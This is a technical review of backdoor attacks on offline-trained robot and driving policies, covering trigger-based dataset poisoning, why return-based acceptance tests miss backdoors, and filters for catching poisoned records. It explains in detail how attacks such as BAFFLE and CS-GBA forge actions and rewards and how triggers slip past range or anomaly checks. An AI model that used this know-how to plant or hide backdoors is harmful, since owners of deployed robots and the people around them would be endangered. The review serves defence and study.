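# Detecting and removing backdoors in offline-trained policies, and whether they survive further training

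## What is a backdoor in an offline-trained policy, and where can a defender act?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained model that makes it do what an attacker chose when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. On other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. The attacker usually plants the rule by tampering with part of the training data. Researchers have built backdoors into text classifiers, face recognisers and video recognisers, where the trigger causes a wrong label. A policy, usually a neural network, maps what an agent observes to an action. A backdoor in a policy makes the agent take a harmful action, which also changes the situation it faces at the next step.

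### Learning from recordings

Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, is a standard test task. At each step, the agent receives a state, 17 numbers that give the positions and velocities of parts of the body, and outputs an action, six numbers that set the torques on six joints. It then receives a reward, which is positive for moving forwards and negative for moving backwards. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode of 1,000 steps, and a good policy reaches about 4,700. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from one episode, and a transition is a single step of a trajectory.

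In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent collects its own trajectories by trial and error, whereas in offline reinforcement learning it learns from a fixed dataset that somebody else collected, without acting in the environment. People usually train offline because collecting fresh data can be expensive or risky, and an untrained robot can do harm while it learns (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021, *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

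The simplest way to use such a dataset is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, as in supervised learning. The result depends heavily on how good the recorded behaviour was. Offline reinforcement learning uses the recorded rewards to try to improve on that behaviour. Most of its algorithms train a critic, a network written Q(s, a) that estimates the expected return from taking action a in state s. They then push the policy towards actions with high estimates.

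The trouble is that the critic has to guess about actions that nobody recorded. Where it guesses too high, the policy learns to prefer exactly those actions, and no contact with the environment corrects the mistake. Offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the data, each in its own way:

- BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) trains a generative model of the recorded behaviour and restricts the policy to actions that this model could produce.
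- CQL (conservative Q-learning) pushes down the critic's estimates for actions outside the data. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the aim as a lower bound: the policy's estimated value should not exceed its true value.
- IQL (implicit Q-learning) never queries the critic about an unrecorded action. Its final step, which *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes out, is a weighted behaviour cloning. The weight on a recorded action grows exponentially with the gap between that action's estimate and the estimate for the state as a whole.
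- TD3+BC takes an existing online algorithm, TD3, and adds a penalty for departing from the recorded action. The policy maximises λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where π(s) is the policy's action, a is the recorded one, and λ sets how much the critic counts against the copying.

All four treat the dataset as the safe region. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this presumes an honest dataset. An action in a record written by an attacker is still a recorded action, so a policy that stays close to the data may also stay close to the poison.

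### How BAFFLE poisons a dataset

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022; published 2024) presents the reference attack on offline reinforcement learning. The attacker can edit only the dataset, has no access to the environment, and does not know which algorithm the victim will run.

The obvious edits don't work well under those limits. An attacker could add a trigger to some states and cut the rewards there, but this only makes the recorded good actions less attractive; it doesn't teach the policy any particular bad one. Copying the lowest-reward actions out of the dataset is no better, since a reasonable policy usually produced the recordings and few of its actions are truly bad. So the attack first manufactures bad actions:

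1. The attacker trains a weak policy on the same dataset with the objective reversed, so that it minimises the return. On Half-Cheetah the ideal weak policy runs backwards as fast as it can. The one that Gong and colleagues obtained had a return of −374.
2. The attacker picks a random share of the transitions (this share is the poisoning rate) and feeds each state s to the weak policy, which returns a bad action.
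3. In each of these transitions the attacker writes the trigger into the state, replaces the recorded action with the bad one, and replaces the reward with a high one, the 75th percentile of all rewards in the dataset. A more extreme reward would be easier to spot.

A record (s, a, r) thus becomes (s + δ, bad action, high reward), where δ stands for the trigger. The plus sign is loose notation, because the trigger replaces part of the state. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the operation as (1 − m) ⊙ s + m ⊙ τ, where m is a mask of zeros and ones that selects entries of the state, and τ contains the trigger values that overwrite them. In the three robot tasks of *BAFFLE*, the mask selects three velocity readings, and the trigger sets each to its median in the dataset. This is an in-distribution trigger, meaning that its values also occur in ordinary data, so a check for out-of-range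 readings would find nothing. In the driving task, the trigger is a white 4 × 4 pixel patch in a 48 × 48 image. Other attacks spread the trigger over time. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes these sequential triggers, such as a particular series of actions over four steps, from instant triggers like those in *BAFFLE*.

Gong and colleagues state the attacker's goal as one objective with two parts:

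min Σ Dist[π(s), π_normal(s)] + Σ Dist[π(s + δ), π_weak(s)]

Both sums run over states, and Dist measures how far apart two policies' action probabilities are. The first sum is small when the victim's policy π matches a normal policy on s, and the second is small when π matches the weak policy on s + δ. The victim's own training reduces both sums, because a policy that learns well from the poisoned dataset will come close to matching in both cases. The attacker never optimises the expression directly.

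How poisoned data creates a backdoor depends on the training method. If the method uses a critic, the high reward raises the critic's estimate for the bad action in triggered states, and the policy follows that estimate. Behaviour cloning ignores rewards, so the policy learns the backdoor by imitating the swapped action. Behaviour cloning can also be attacked without swapping actions. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) reports a clean-label attack, in which the recorded actions stay correct. A small red patch in 2.31% of the training data was enough to make the cloned policy respond predictably to the patch. A defender could not detect this attack by looking for wrong actions in the dataset.

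### What the trigger costs

Gong and colleagues tested four tasks: Half-Cheetah, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2D, and Carla-Lane, where the agent keeps a simulated car in its lane. For each task, they poisoned 10% of the data and then trained agents with nine offline algorithms, including behaviour cloning and the four described above. They averaged every result over 100 test episodes.

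When the trigger appeared once and stayed for 20 consecutive steps, the agents lost on average 63.2% of their return on Hopper, 53.9% on Half-Cheetah, 64.7% on Walker2D and 47.4% on Carla-Lane. A single-step trigger every 50 steps also took up 20 of the 1,000 steps in a robot episode, but it reduced return by only 28.3%, 12.9% and 14.9% on the three robot tasks, presumably because a robot can recover more easily from one bad torque than from twenty in a row. All nine algorithms were vulnerable. Averaged over the four tasks, the 20-step trigger reduced return by 49.5% for CQL, 53.0% for IQL, 56.5% for BCQ, 59.9% for behaviour cloning and 61.9% for TD3+BC, so conservatism gave at most modest protection.

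Overwriting three sensor readings could upset any robot, so Gong and colleagues also tested the triggers on agents trained on clean data. When the triggers appeared for one step in every 20, these agents lost 3.3% on average, while poisoned agents lost 27.4%. Most of the poisoned agents' loss on this schedule therefore comes from the learned rule. The control did not include a 20-step burst, which might disturb a clean agent rather more.

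Gong and colleagues report percentages that are misleading for agents that perform badly even without the trigger. They rescale each return so that the deliberately weak policy scores zero and the best clean agent scores one, then take the relative change. This works for a competent agent such as CQL on Half-Cheetah, whose return fell from 4,700 to 1,710, a 58.9% loss. But the agent trained with an offline version of SAC (soft actor-critic) scored −300 on Half-Cheetah with no trigger present, barely above the weak policy. The trigger lowered its score to −325, and the rescaling turns that 25-point drop into a 33.8% loss. On Carla-Lane, the SAC agent fell from −16 to −135, which counts as a 94% loss.

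Each headline figure is a plain mean of nine such percentages, so the failed agents distort it, and they can do so in either direction. The SAC agent on Hopper hardly reacted to the trigger, and leaving it out would raise the average from 63.2% to about 71%. The driving figure is the weakest of the four because five of the nine driving agents scored below 50 without any trigger, compared with 440 for the best clean agent. The mean loss for the other four agents is about 34%.

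*BAFFLE*'s results have been only partly replicated. Zhao and colleagues re-ran the attack as a baseline for their own. For CQL on Half-Cheetah with the 20-step trigger, they measured a fall from 4,695 to 4,576, whereas *BAFFLE* reports a fall from 4,700 to 1,710. With a trigger at every tenth step the two groups nearly agree (2,944 and 3,048), and on Walker2D the 20-step results for CQL are of the same order (2,175 and 1,656). So a second group did reproduce the backdoor, but the damage from a long trigger on Half-Cheetah differs greatly between the two implementations, and it isn't clear why. Zhao and colleagues also had little reason to tune a competing attack. The large losses in *BAFFLE* are best read as possible rather than reliable effects of the attack.

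All of this happened in simulation, where the experimenter can write the trigger directly into the state. On a real machine the trigger has to come in through the sensors, and Wang and colleagues note that sensor fusion and redundancy make that harder for readings such as velocity. It is easier to get a trigger in through a camera. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered five demonstration episodes, a tenth of the training set, and used ordinary workshop objects as triggers on two real industrial arms. The arms failed in the way the attacker intended in 8 to 10 of every 10 triggered runs.

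### Five chances to act

A defender can intervene at five points: the dataset, the finished policy, further training, the acceptance test and run time. Which of these are available depends on what the defender has access to.

Anyone who holds the raw recordings can search for suspicious trajectories and drop them before training starts. Gong and colleagues also suggest that dataset owners publish a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever anyone alters the file, so that users can check their copy. This catches tampering after publication. It can't detect poison that was already in the dataset, as in the attack Wang and colleagues assume, where a legitimate contributor uploads poisoned trajectories to a shared dataset.

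Many users download a finished policy and never see its training data. They can still search the weights for traces of the hidden rule, try to reconstruct the trigger, or remove neurons that seem to serve the rule. In practice they also need some ordinary observations to run through the network. Inspecting the weights matters most when the attacker controls the training as well as some of the data. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies that case for vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The attacker poisons only 1% of the demonstrations but also runs the fine-tuning, with separate updates for clean and poisoned examples. A buyer who later received the demonstrations and filtered them perfectly would still have a backdoored policy unless they also retrained it.

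Further training requires the weights and a trustworthy source of data or experience. Clean fine-tuning uses data the defender believes to be unpoisoned, though the backdoors largely survived it in the one test that Gong and colleagues ran. Offline-to-online training, which continues with reinforcement learning after the offline phase, uses a live environment or a simulator. A simulator deserves as much suspicion as a dataset. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) built one that implants a backdoor by itself. It occasionally inserts the trigger into the state. If the agent then fails to take the attacker's chosen action, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for several steps. This lowers the return, so the agent learns to take the chosen action. The attacker needs no access to the rewards, and the backdoor carried over to a physical wheeled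 robot.

The acceptance test, a check that a policy must pass before deployment, requires the least access. The policy usually has to reach a minimum average return over a set of test episodes. The defender must be able to run the policy in a simulator or at a test site, but doesn't need its weights or training data. The test measures behavior only in the situations it includes, so a backdoored policy can pass if the trigger never appears. In *BAFFLE*, the return of poisoned agents fell by an average of only 3.4% when no trigger was present.

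The defender's last chance to act is at run time, which requires access to each observation before the policy acts on it and the ability to clean the observation or override the action. *PolicyGuard* (2026) and *BehaviorGuard* are recent defences of this type for reinforcement-learning agents. The safety monitors already on industrial robots are a poor substitute because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, they enforce limits on joints, torque and force, and an arm can smoothly drop a workpiece or insert a battery the wrong way round without breaking any of them. Zhang and colleagues' own run-time defence erases suspicious objects from the camera image and leaves the policy unchanged. It still needs the policy's internal attention maps, to find which parts of the image the policy attends to, and a set of clean demonstrations, to learn which parts of the scene belong to the task.

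## Why can a backdoored policy pass a test of its average return?

A backdoored policy can pass an acceptance test because the trigger appears too rarely to change the average return much, or because the attacker withholds the trigger until after the test. Running more test episodes helps when the trigger is rare, but not when the attacker is withholding it.

### How an average hides a rare loss

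Suppose the trigger occurs in a fraction p of episodes and lowers the return of each by L points. The expected return then falls by pL. If p = 0.001 and L = 2,000, which is a little under half of a good Half-Cheetah return, the expected return falls by 2 points. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 300, the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of 300/√100 = 30 points, so the fall is one fifteenth of the standard error. There is also a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance that the trigger appears in none of the 100 episodes.

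Even if the trigger occurs once during a test, the tester is unlikely to notice the backdoor from the average alone. One triggered episode in 100 lowers the average by 20 points, which is less than one standard error. But that episode's return is more than six standard deviations below the others, so anyone who read the individual returns would notice it. Scoring a policy by its worst episodes is therefore an easy improvement on scoring it by the mean. It requires no knowledge of the trigger, though the trigger must still occur during the test. It also works best on policies that rarely fail for other reasons, because a fall caused by the trigger wouldn't stand out in a one-legged robot that sometimes falls anyway.

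A tester can also count failures. If a policy fails in a fraction q of episodes, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − q)ⁿ. For n = 100, this chance drops to 5% at q = 0.0295. A tester who sees no failures in 100 episodes can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3% (the rule of thumb is 3/n). The trigger rate in the example is thirty times smaller than this bound. The table continues the example for longer tests.

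| Test episodes | Standard error of the average | Chance of never meeting the trigger | Upper bound on the failure rate if no episode fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 90% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.005% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | practically zero | 0.003% |

The backdoor lowers the expected return by 2 points in every row, so detecting it from the average takes something like 100,000 episodes. Counting failures gives a 95% chance of detecting it within 3,000 episodes.

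These numbers are plausible. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, using ordinary online reinforcement learning and no poisoning. Their median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. It had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and a test of the same length would still have had a more than 5% chance of recording no fall. They also compared 50 versions of one agent from different stages of training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

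### When the attacker decides whether the trigger appears

The calculation so far assumes that the trigger is as common in testing as in use. That is reasonable if the trigger is a gust of wind, but not if an attacker controls it. If the trigger's frequency is p_test in the test and p_use after deployment, the test measures the clean return minus p_test × L, while the owner will lose p_use × L. The attacker can keep p_test at zero and choose any p_use.

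Gong and colleagues assume that the developers test the agent in normal situations and deploy it before the attacker presents the trigger, for instance by putting a small sign beside the road. A tester who ran 100,000 episodes without a failure could still correctly quote the 0.003% bound for episodes without the sign. Some backdoors don't exist yet at the time of the test, because they appear only after the owner deletes certain training data.

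Estimating the return from logged data, called off-policy evaluation, can miss a backdoor for the same reason. Owners do this when running a new policy would be expensive or dangerous. One common method, importance sampling, reweights the recorded trajectories, giving more weight to those more likely under the new policy than under the policy that recorded them. Uesato and colleagues, who use importance sampling to estimate failure rates, state that for the estimate to be unbiased, the sampling distribution must give some probability to every situation that contributes to the quantity being estimated. Logs without the trigger give triggered situations no probability, so there are no records of them to reweight.

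The problem is worse if the owner evaluates the policy on the poisoned dataset. That dataset includes the triggered records, but each one pairs the bad action with a forged high reward, so an estimate that relies on them would count the backdoor behavior as good performance.

An attacker can also distort the estimate of a policy's return by corrupting the logged data behind it. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2024) reports that corrupting 3% to 5% of the logged states produced errors of more than 340% in the estimated value of the optimal policy on an HIV task, and more than 100% on MountainCar, a small standard control problem. These attacks didn't involve a backdoor, but stakeholders often deploy a policy only once its estimated value is high enough, so an acceptance test that uses logs from an untrusted source can be manipulated even when the policy is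 sound.

### What poisoned policies score without the trigger

If poisoning damaged ordinary performance, a test of average return would detect it even if the trigger never appeared. At a poisoning rate of 10%, Gong and colleagues measured average losses of 9.6% on Hopper, 0.3% on Half-Cheetah, 3.0% on Walker2D and 0.7% on Carla-Lane, for an overall average of 3.4%. Much of the Hopper loss comes from one algorithm, BEAR, which lost about 35% and is known to give erratic results on that task. All the other agents reportedly lost less than 6.1%.

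A loss of this size is small compared with the differences between algorithms. Across the nine algorithms, the poisoned agents' returns on Hopper without the trigger ranged from 496 for SAC to 3,578 for PLAS-P. SAC widens that range because it does badly offline, but two respectable algorithms, IQL and CQL, also differed widely on Walker2D, scoring 1,629 and 3,507. A buyer who sees a return 3% below the best published one has no reason to suspect poisoning. To isolate the loss, they would need a clean copy of the data, and if they had one they would simply use it. They would also have to train a second agent on that copy with the same algorithm, and probably several, because training runs differ by chance.

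*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* gives an even clearer example. It used Car Racing, a simple driving game in which the policy sees a 96 × 96 pixel image and chooses among five actions. The attack put a 3 × 3 red patch on 5% of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerated. The resulting policies earned an average reward of 839, against 841 for policies cloned from clean data, with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.7, so they could not be distinguished by average return. When the patch appeared, the poisoned policies chose to accelerate 96% of the time, compared with 31% for the clean ones. The average reward stayed roughly stable until the patch was on 70% to 80% of the acceleration frames.

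Poisoning sometimes harms ordinary performance, though. When Zhao and colleagues applied Gong and colleagues' attack to Hopper with CQL, the clean return fell to 951 from a benign level of about 2,000, so that agent would fail any sensible return test. Zhao and colleagues' own attack, which alters only 5% of the data, left the clean return at 1,941.

Zhao and colleagues blame the trigger, arguing that median values are so common that the agent confuses normal states with triggered ones. They chose a rarer combination of values for their own attack. Their experiments only partly support this explanation. When they replaced their trigger with the median one, the clean return dropped to 978. But it also dropped to 997 when they kept their trigger and changed how they generated bad actions, and to 937 when they kept both their trigger and their method of generating actions but doubled the poisoning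 rate to 10%. These similar drops suggest that CQL on this dataset has a tipping point that several changes to the poisoning can push it past, and the median trigger may be just one of them.

The collapse also seems specific to the task and the data. On Half-Cheetah with CQL, the two attacks left clean returns of 4,695 and 4,726. Gong and colleagues saw no such collapse with CQL on Hopper, where their poisoned agent scored 3,075. But their dataset included expert recordings, while Zhao and colleagues used one of medium quality.

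The collapse points to a difficulty for an attacker who can edit the dataset but has no access to the environment: they can't run the poisoned policy to check that it still passes. A return test is therefore worth keeping as protection against clumsy poisoning, but it works only if the tester knows roughly what a clean agent should score. Public benchmarks like Hopper have published scores, but a company with its own robot and its own task may have nothing to compare with, and might accept 951 as the best that its data could give.

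### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

Engineers who test aircraft systems and self-driving cars have long dealt with failures that random testing misses. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, divides the work into finding disturbances that make a system fail (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The surveyed methods treat the system as a black box in a simulator, so they would suit a buyer without access to the weights or training data.

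Uesato and colleagues search over starting conditions, such as the humanoid's initial pose or the shape of a race track. Failures of the finished agent are too rare to learn from, so they use its past:

1. During training, they record each starting condition, the stage of training and whether the agent failed. Early versions fail often.
2. They train a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from a given start.
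3. To test the finished agent, they draw many starting conditions at random, run only the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeat until the agent fails.

In the median case, this method found a humanoid failure after 33 episodes, while random testing needed about 3,100 times as many. In the driving simulator it took 5 episodes, and random testing needed 198 times as many. The same predictor also speeds up estimates of the failure rate. The tester samples risky starts more often, then gives their results less weight to compensate. For the humanoid, this estimate came within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time with 15,000 episodes, where random testing needed 510,000.

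This search probably wouldn't find a backdoor. It draws its starting conditions only from the distribution on which the agent trained, a restriction Uesato and colleagues chose deliberately, so it can't find the trigger if none of those conditions contains it. The method also assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to the final version's failures, and they acknowledge that it is insufficient where this doesn't hold. A half-trained humanoid falls because it balances badly, and its falls don't help a tester find a trigger such as a white patch in the corner of an image. Offline training also produces no episodes, so a tester would have to run intermediate versions of the policy in a simulator, and someone who downloads a finished policy seldom has those versions.

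Adaptive stress testing searches over whole sequences of events. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) trains a second reinforcement-learning agent whose actions disturb the first, through wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. In the loop described in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator returns at each step how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. The second agent's reward depends on both, so it learns to find the most likely path to a failure. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, to find the most likely ways for two or three aircraft to come dangerously close.

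Here the tester must supply a probability model of the disturbances, and that model must be able to generate the trigger. A model of wind and traffic will never generate a sticker on a road sign. Even if the model does include the trigger, the preference for likely failures makes it harder to find. Suppose a sensor-noise model gives the trigger pattern a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step, independently of the other steps. Twenty consecutive steps of it then have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, and almost any ordinary fall would score higher. Maximising likelihood is appropriate when the disturbances occur naturally, but an attacker has no reason to choose likely ones, so a tester looking for backdoors would have to weaken or drop that part of the reward.

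The differential version of the method looks more promising here. It runs two systems side by side and searches for disturbances that make one fail but not the other. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it replaces. Given a suspect policy and a trusted policy for the same task, such a search would skip the failures common to both and concentrate on those unique to the suspect. The trigger must still be among the disturbances searched, and the tester needs a trusted policy nearly as good as the suspect one. Lee and colleagues also point out that a falsification search that finds no failures generally can't prove that there are none.

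*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the search more efficient but doesn't remove this dependence. Its method combines a stand-in that is easier to test, such as a simulator, with a small number of tests on the real target. It uses the target tests to correct the stand-in's predictions, then picks scenarios that are likely to cause failures and that differ from those already tried. It found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods on the same testing budget. In the robot-arm task, 19 numbers describe a scenario, covering the positions of objects, the distracting items on the table and the camera's pose. This kind of search might find a trigger that is an ordinary workshop object if the tester had listed that object as a distractor. But the method favours realistic scenarios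 that have many similar ones around them, and in the experiments it chose from a fixed collection.

*ROBOGATE* (2026) is closer to an acceptance test in the sense used here. It argues that robotics has no established equivalent of the hard pass/fail check that software companies run before a release, and it proposes one with thresholds taken from industrial safety standards. It samples mostly near the boundary between settings where the robot succeeds and settings where it fails, then uses logistic regression to estimate risk from the results. This suits failures that become gradually more likely, for example as an object gets heavier. But a backdoored policy may succeed at every setting near the trigger, so there would be no gradual rise in failures to guide the sampling towards it.

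*StressDream* (2026) steers a video world model, a network that predicts future camera images from a robot's actions, towards pessimistic outcomes. The model then predicts worse results for the same actions, which exposes plans that succeeded partly by luck. But a backdoor changes the actions themselves, and it would do so in a predicted scene only if that scene contained the trigger.

### Altering what the policy observes

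A tester can also search for the trigger by making many changes to the observations and checking whether the policy's behaviour changes more than it should. This comes closest to testing for a backdoor directly, but it also requires the most knowledge about the trigger.

The trigger used by Gong and colleagues overwrites three of Half-Cheetah's 17 readings, which can be chosen in 680 ways. A tester who somehow knew that the attacker used median values could try all 680 in a simulator. With ten candidate values for each reading, the number rises to 680,000, and it grows further if the trigger might involve two readings or four. In the driving task, a 4 × 4 patch of one colour can occupy 2,025 positions in a 48 × 48 image, and other colours and sizes add more patterns to test. If the trigger is a physical object in front of a camera, the tester has no natural list of candidates to work through.

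The guess at the trigger doesn't have to be exact. Gong and colleagues added random noise to their triggers, of the kind that sensors or poor light might cause, and the average loss hardly changed, from 31.0% to 30.4%. So a fairly coarse grid of values might be enough, though they didn't measure how much a pattern can differ from the true trigger and still activate the backdoor.

Timing is a harder problem, because even the right trigger can leave the return almost unchanged if it appears too rarely. Zhao and colleagues tested their own trigger on Hopper with CQL, and it reduced the return from 1,941 to 33 when it appeared every 10 steps. The return was 1,377 with the trigger every 20 steps and 1,930 with it every 50, which would look normal. Gong and colleagues recorded a small rise for CQL on Walker2D with a trigger every 50 steps, from 3,507 to 3,651.

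An attacker can do far more damage by choosing when the trigger appears. In the driving study, *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, the attacker could show the red patch 100 times per run. Showing it at random times reduced the average reward from 833 to 795, a difference of about two standard errors. The attacker then showed it only when the policy was almost certain of its next action and that action was something other than accelerating, which probably happens in bends or other places where only one action will work. With the same number of appearances, the average reward fell to −4,732. The standard error was 1,179, so the damage varied widely between runs, but the drop was more than four times that error. A tester who guessed the trigger exactly but inserted it at random times might have seen only the 38-point drop and approved the policy.

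A fairly simple remedy is to compare actions as well as returns. The patch that lowered the return so little at random times still made the policy accelerate in 96% of the frames that contained it. A tester who recorded the policy's actions with and without each alteration would see that immediately, without waiting for a bend. Overwriting sensor readings disturbs clean policies a little too, so the tester again needs a trusted policy as a baseline. The tester also needs to try alterations in combination. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) demonstrate in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* that a backdoor in a vision-language-action policy can require several conditions at once, so a policy may behave perfectly in an audit that reproduces only some of them.

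## Can poisoned trajectories be filtered out before training?

A poisoned dataset has to contain the trigger, often in thousands of records, so a defender who has the data is more likely to find it than one who can only test the finished policy. Fairly simple checks would probably expose the best-known attacks on offline reinforcement learning, because those attacks overwrite recorded numbers without keeping them consistent with the surrounding data. The same checks would be much less effective against an attacker who records a robot actually performing the bad behaviour. Hardly anyone has tried these checks on backdoored data, so for now these judgments are based mainly on how the attacks work.

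### Provenance

Users who check a dataset against its published hash need to get the hash from somewhere the attacker can't edit, since anyone who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the hash listed beside it. A digital signature avoids this problem because an attacker can't produce a valid one without the owner's private key.

Neither helps against a dishonest contributor. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), which tests trigger-word backdoors on a real robot, raises this danger for shared community datasets. Recording who contributed each trajectory is more useful against such contributors. Users could leave out contributors they don't know, or train one policy with a contributor's data and one without it and compare the two policies' actions. If they find one bad trajectory, they also know which others to distrust. But a contributor with a good reputation can still be dishonest,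 and a small share of the data may be enough to do harm. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) gave an attacker access to only 1% of a Walker2D dataset and cut a CQL agent's return by 70%. That attack uses no trigger and makes the agent bad at its task.

### Checking the readings in each state

The simplest statistical filter checks each sensor reading separately and flags any record with a reading outside the usual range in trusted data, say the 1st to the 99th percentile. The trigger used by Gong and colleagues passes this filter because it consists of median values.

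Simply counting repeated values might work better on that trigger. The attack writes the same three velocities and the same reward into every poisoned record, so at a poisoning rate of 10%, a dataset of a million transitions contains 100,000 copies of each number. Continuous readings stored to many decimal places rarely repeat exactly, so the trigger would appear at the top of a list of the most frequent values in each column. The attacker could evade this check by adding a little noise to each copy. This would probably weaken the backdoor only slightly, because noise in the trigger at test time had little effect, though Gong and colleagues didn't try noise in the training data.

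Zhao and colleagues designed the trigger in *CS-GBA* to pass range checks while remaining easy for the policy to recognise. They compute the correlations between all the readings, choose a reading that is strongly correlated with others, and set it to its 95th percentile, leaving the rest unchanged. This produces a rare combination of readings in which each value is still within its usual range.

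Finding a rare combination requires a filter that looks at the readings jointly. A standard one uses the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

1. From trusted states, the defender computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how each pair of readings varies together.
2. For each state x in the suspect dataset, the defender computes D². Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more when it goes against the usual correlations.
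3. The defender flags states whose D² exceeds a cut-off. If the 17 Half-Cheetah readings were normally distributed, one clean state in 1,000 would exceed 40.8.

Suppose two jointly normal readings have a correlation of 0.9 and are each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 95th percentile of the first is 1.645, which one clean record in 20 exceeds. An attacker writes this value into a record where the second reading is −0.5. In clean records with that second reading, the first has a mean of 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.436. The forged value is therefore (1.645 + 0.45)/0.436 = 4.8 standard deviations from that mean. The pair's squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is 23.4, which only about one clean pair in 118,000 would exceed.

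Whether the filter catches a forged value depends on the record. If the partner were at +1.5, the forged value would be only 0.7 conditional standard deviations from its conditional mean, and the filter would miss it. If an attacker ignored the partner when choosing records, about 65% of the forged records would be more than three conditional standard deviations out, compared with 0.3% of clean records. A weaker correlation would also make the forged value in the example stand out less. At 0.5 instead of 0.9, it would be only 2.2 conditional standard deviations out.

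The defender also needs trusted data for the first step, because poisoned records distort the estimates of μ and Σ. In the example, poisoning 5% of the records lowers the measured correlation from 0.9 to 0.82, and the forged value is then 3.4 conditional standard deviations from the conditional mean instead of 4.8.

Zhao and colleagues write that their trigger bypasses anomaly-detection filters, but they tested it only against three conservative learning algorithms, not against a filter. With the trigger at every tenth step on Walker2D, the return fell from 3,430 to 452 for CQL, from 1,429 to 141 for IQL and from 2,035 to 372 for BCQ. These algorithms are cautious about unrecorded actions, but none of them screens out records with strange states. The experiment therefore shows that conservative training doesn't stop the attack, but not whether a filter on the joint distribution would. Such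 a filter looks for records in low-density regions of that distribution, which is where Zhao and colleagues say the triggered states lie.

Filtering would be harder on real robot data than in the example. A running robot's states repeat in a rough loop, and an ellipsoid fitted around a loop includes the empty middle as normal. Measuring the distance to the nearest trusted states would avoid this but would take more computation. Zhao and colleagues poison the 5% of records with the largest temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the critic's estimate for a step and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Choosing records at random made the attack much weaker, with a triggered return on Walker2D of 2,972 instead of 452. Records with large errors are probably unusual already, so the poisoned records may lie among natural outliers.

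### Filtering whole trajectories

A defender can also score each trajectory as a whole. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a density filter that does this in safe reinforcement learning, where each step has a cost for breaking a safety rule as well as a reward. The filter plots every trajectory by its total reward and total cost, divides the plot into a grid, and removes the trajectories in nearly empty cells.

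They built the filter to remove lucky accidents, which are trajectories that record a high reward and a low cost even though the policy behind them was poor. To simulate these, they took a dataset from a drone-flying task and relabelled between 0.1% and 2% of its high-cost trajectories as low-cost. They then filtered the data and trained a policy for each relabelling rate. Costs above 1 are unsafe. The policies had costs of 0.70, 0.72, 0.99 and 0.75 at the four lower rates, and 1.32 at 2%, compared with 0.58 for a policy trained on the clean dataset. The filter also removed some normal trajectories.

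It's hard to tell how much the filter helped, because the comparison includes no policy trained on the outliers without protection. An alternative that kept the outliers but reduced their influence on a later relabelling step stayed below 1 at all five rates.

None of these outliers was a backdoor, and the filter would probably miss one. If an attacker poisons 10% of transitions at random, as Gong and colleagues do, each 1,000-step trajectory contains about 100 forged rewards. The returns all shift by a similar amount, so no trajectory ends up alone in its cell. Many robot demonstrations have no rewards or costs at all, so the filter could not be used on them.

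A grid like this can also increase the share of poison. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), from the same group, uses one to discard trajectories from crowded cells instead, to keep the data diverse. If a dataset of 10,000 trajectories contained ten poisoned ones in sparse cells, thinning it to 1,000 would leave all ten and raise their share from 0.1% to 1%. It is therefore safer to look for poison before thinning a dataset.

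### Checking that the records agree with each other

The readings in a trajectory constrain one another. The next state has to follow from the current state and action, and the reward has to fit that transition. An attacker who overwrites a few readings breaks some of these relations.

The check that takes the least computation compares neighbouring records and needs no model. Many datasets store each transition with its next state, which should equal the state in the following record. Zhao and colleagues' procedure changes a chosen record's state, action and reward but not its next state, and it leaves the preceding record unchanged. The check would therefore expose almost every altered state, provided the dataset keeps its original order. An attacker who knew about the check could defeat it by copying the altered state into the preceding record's next state.

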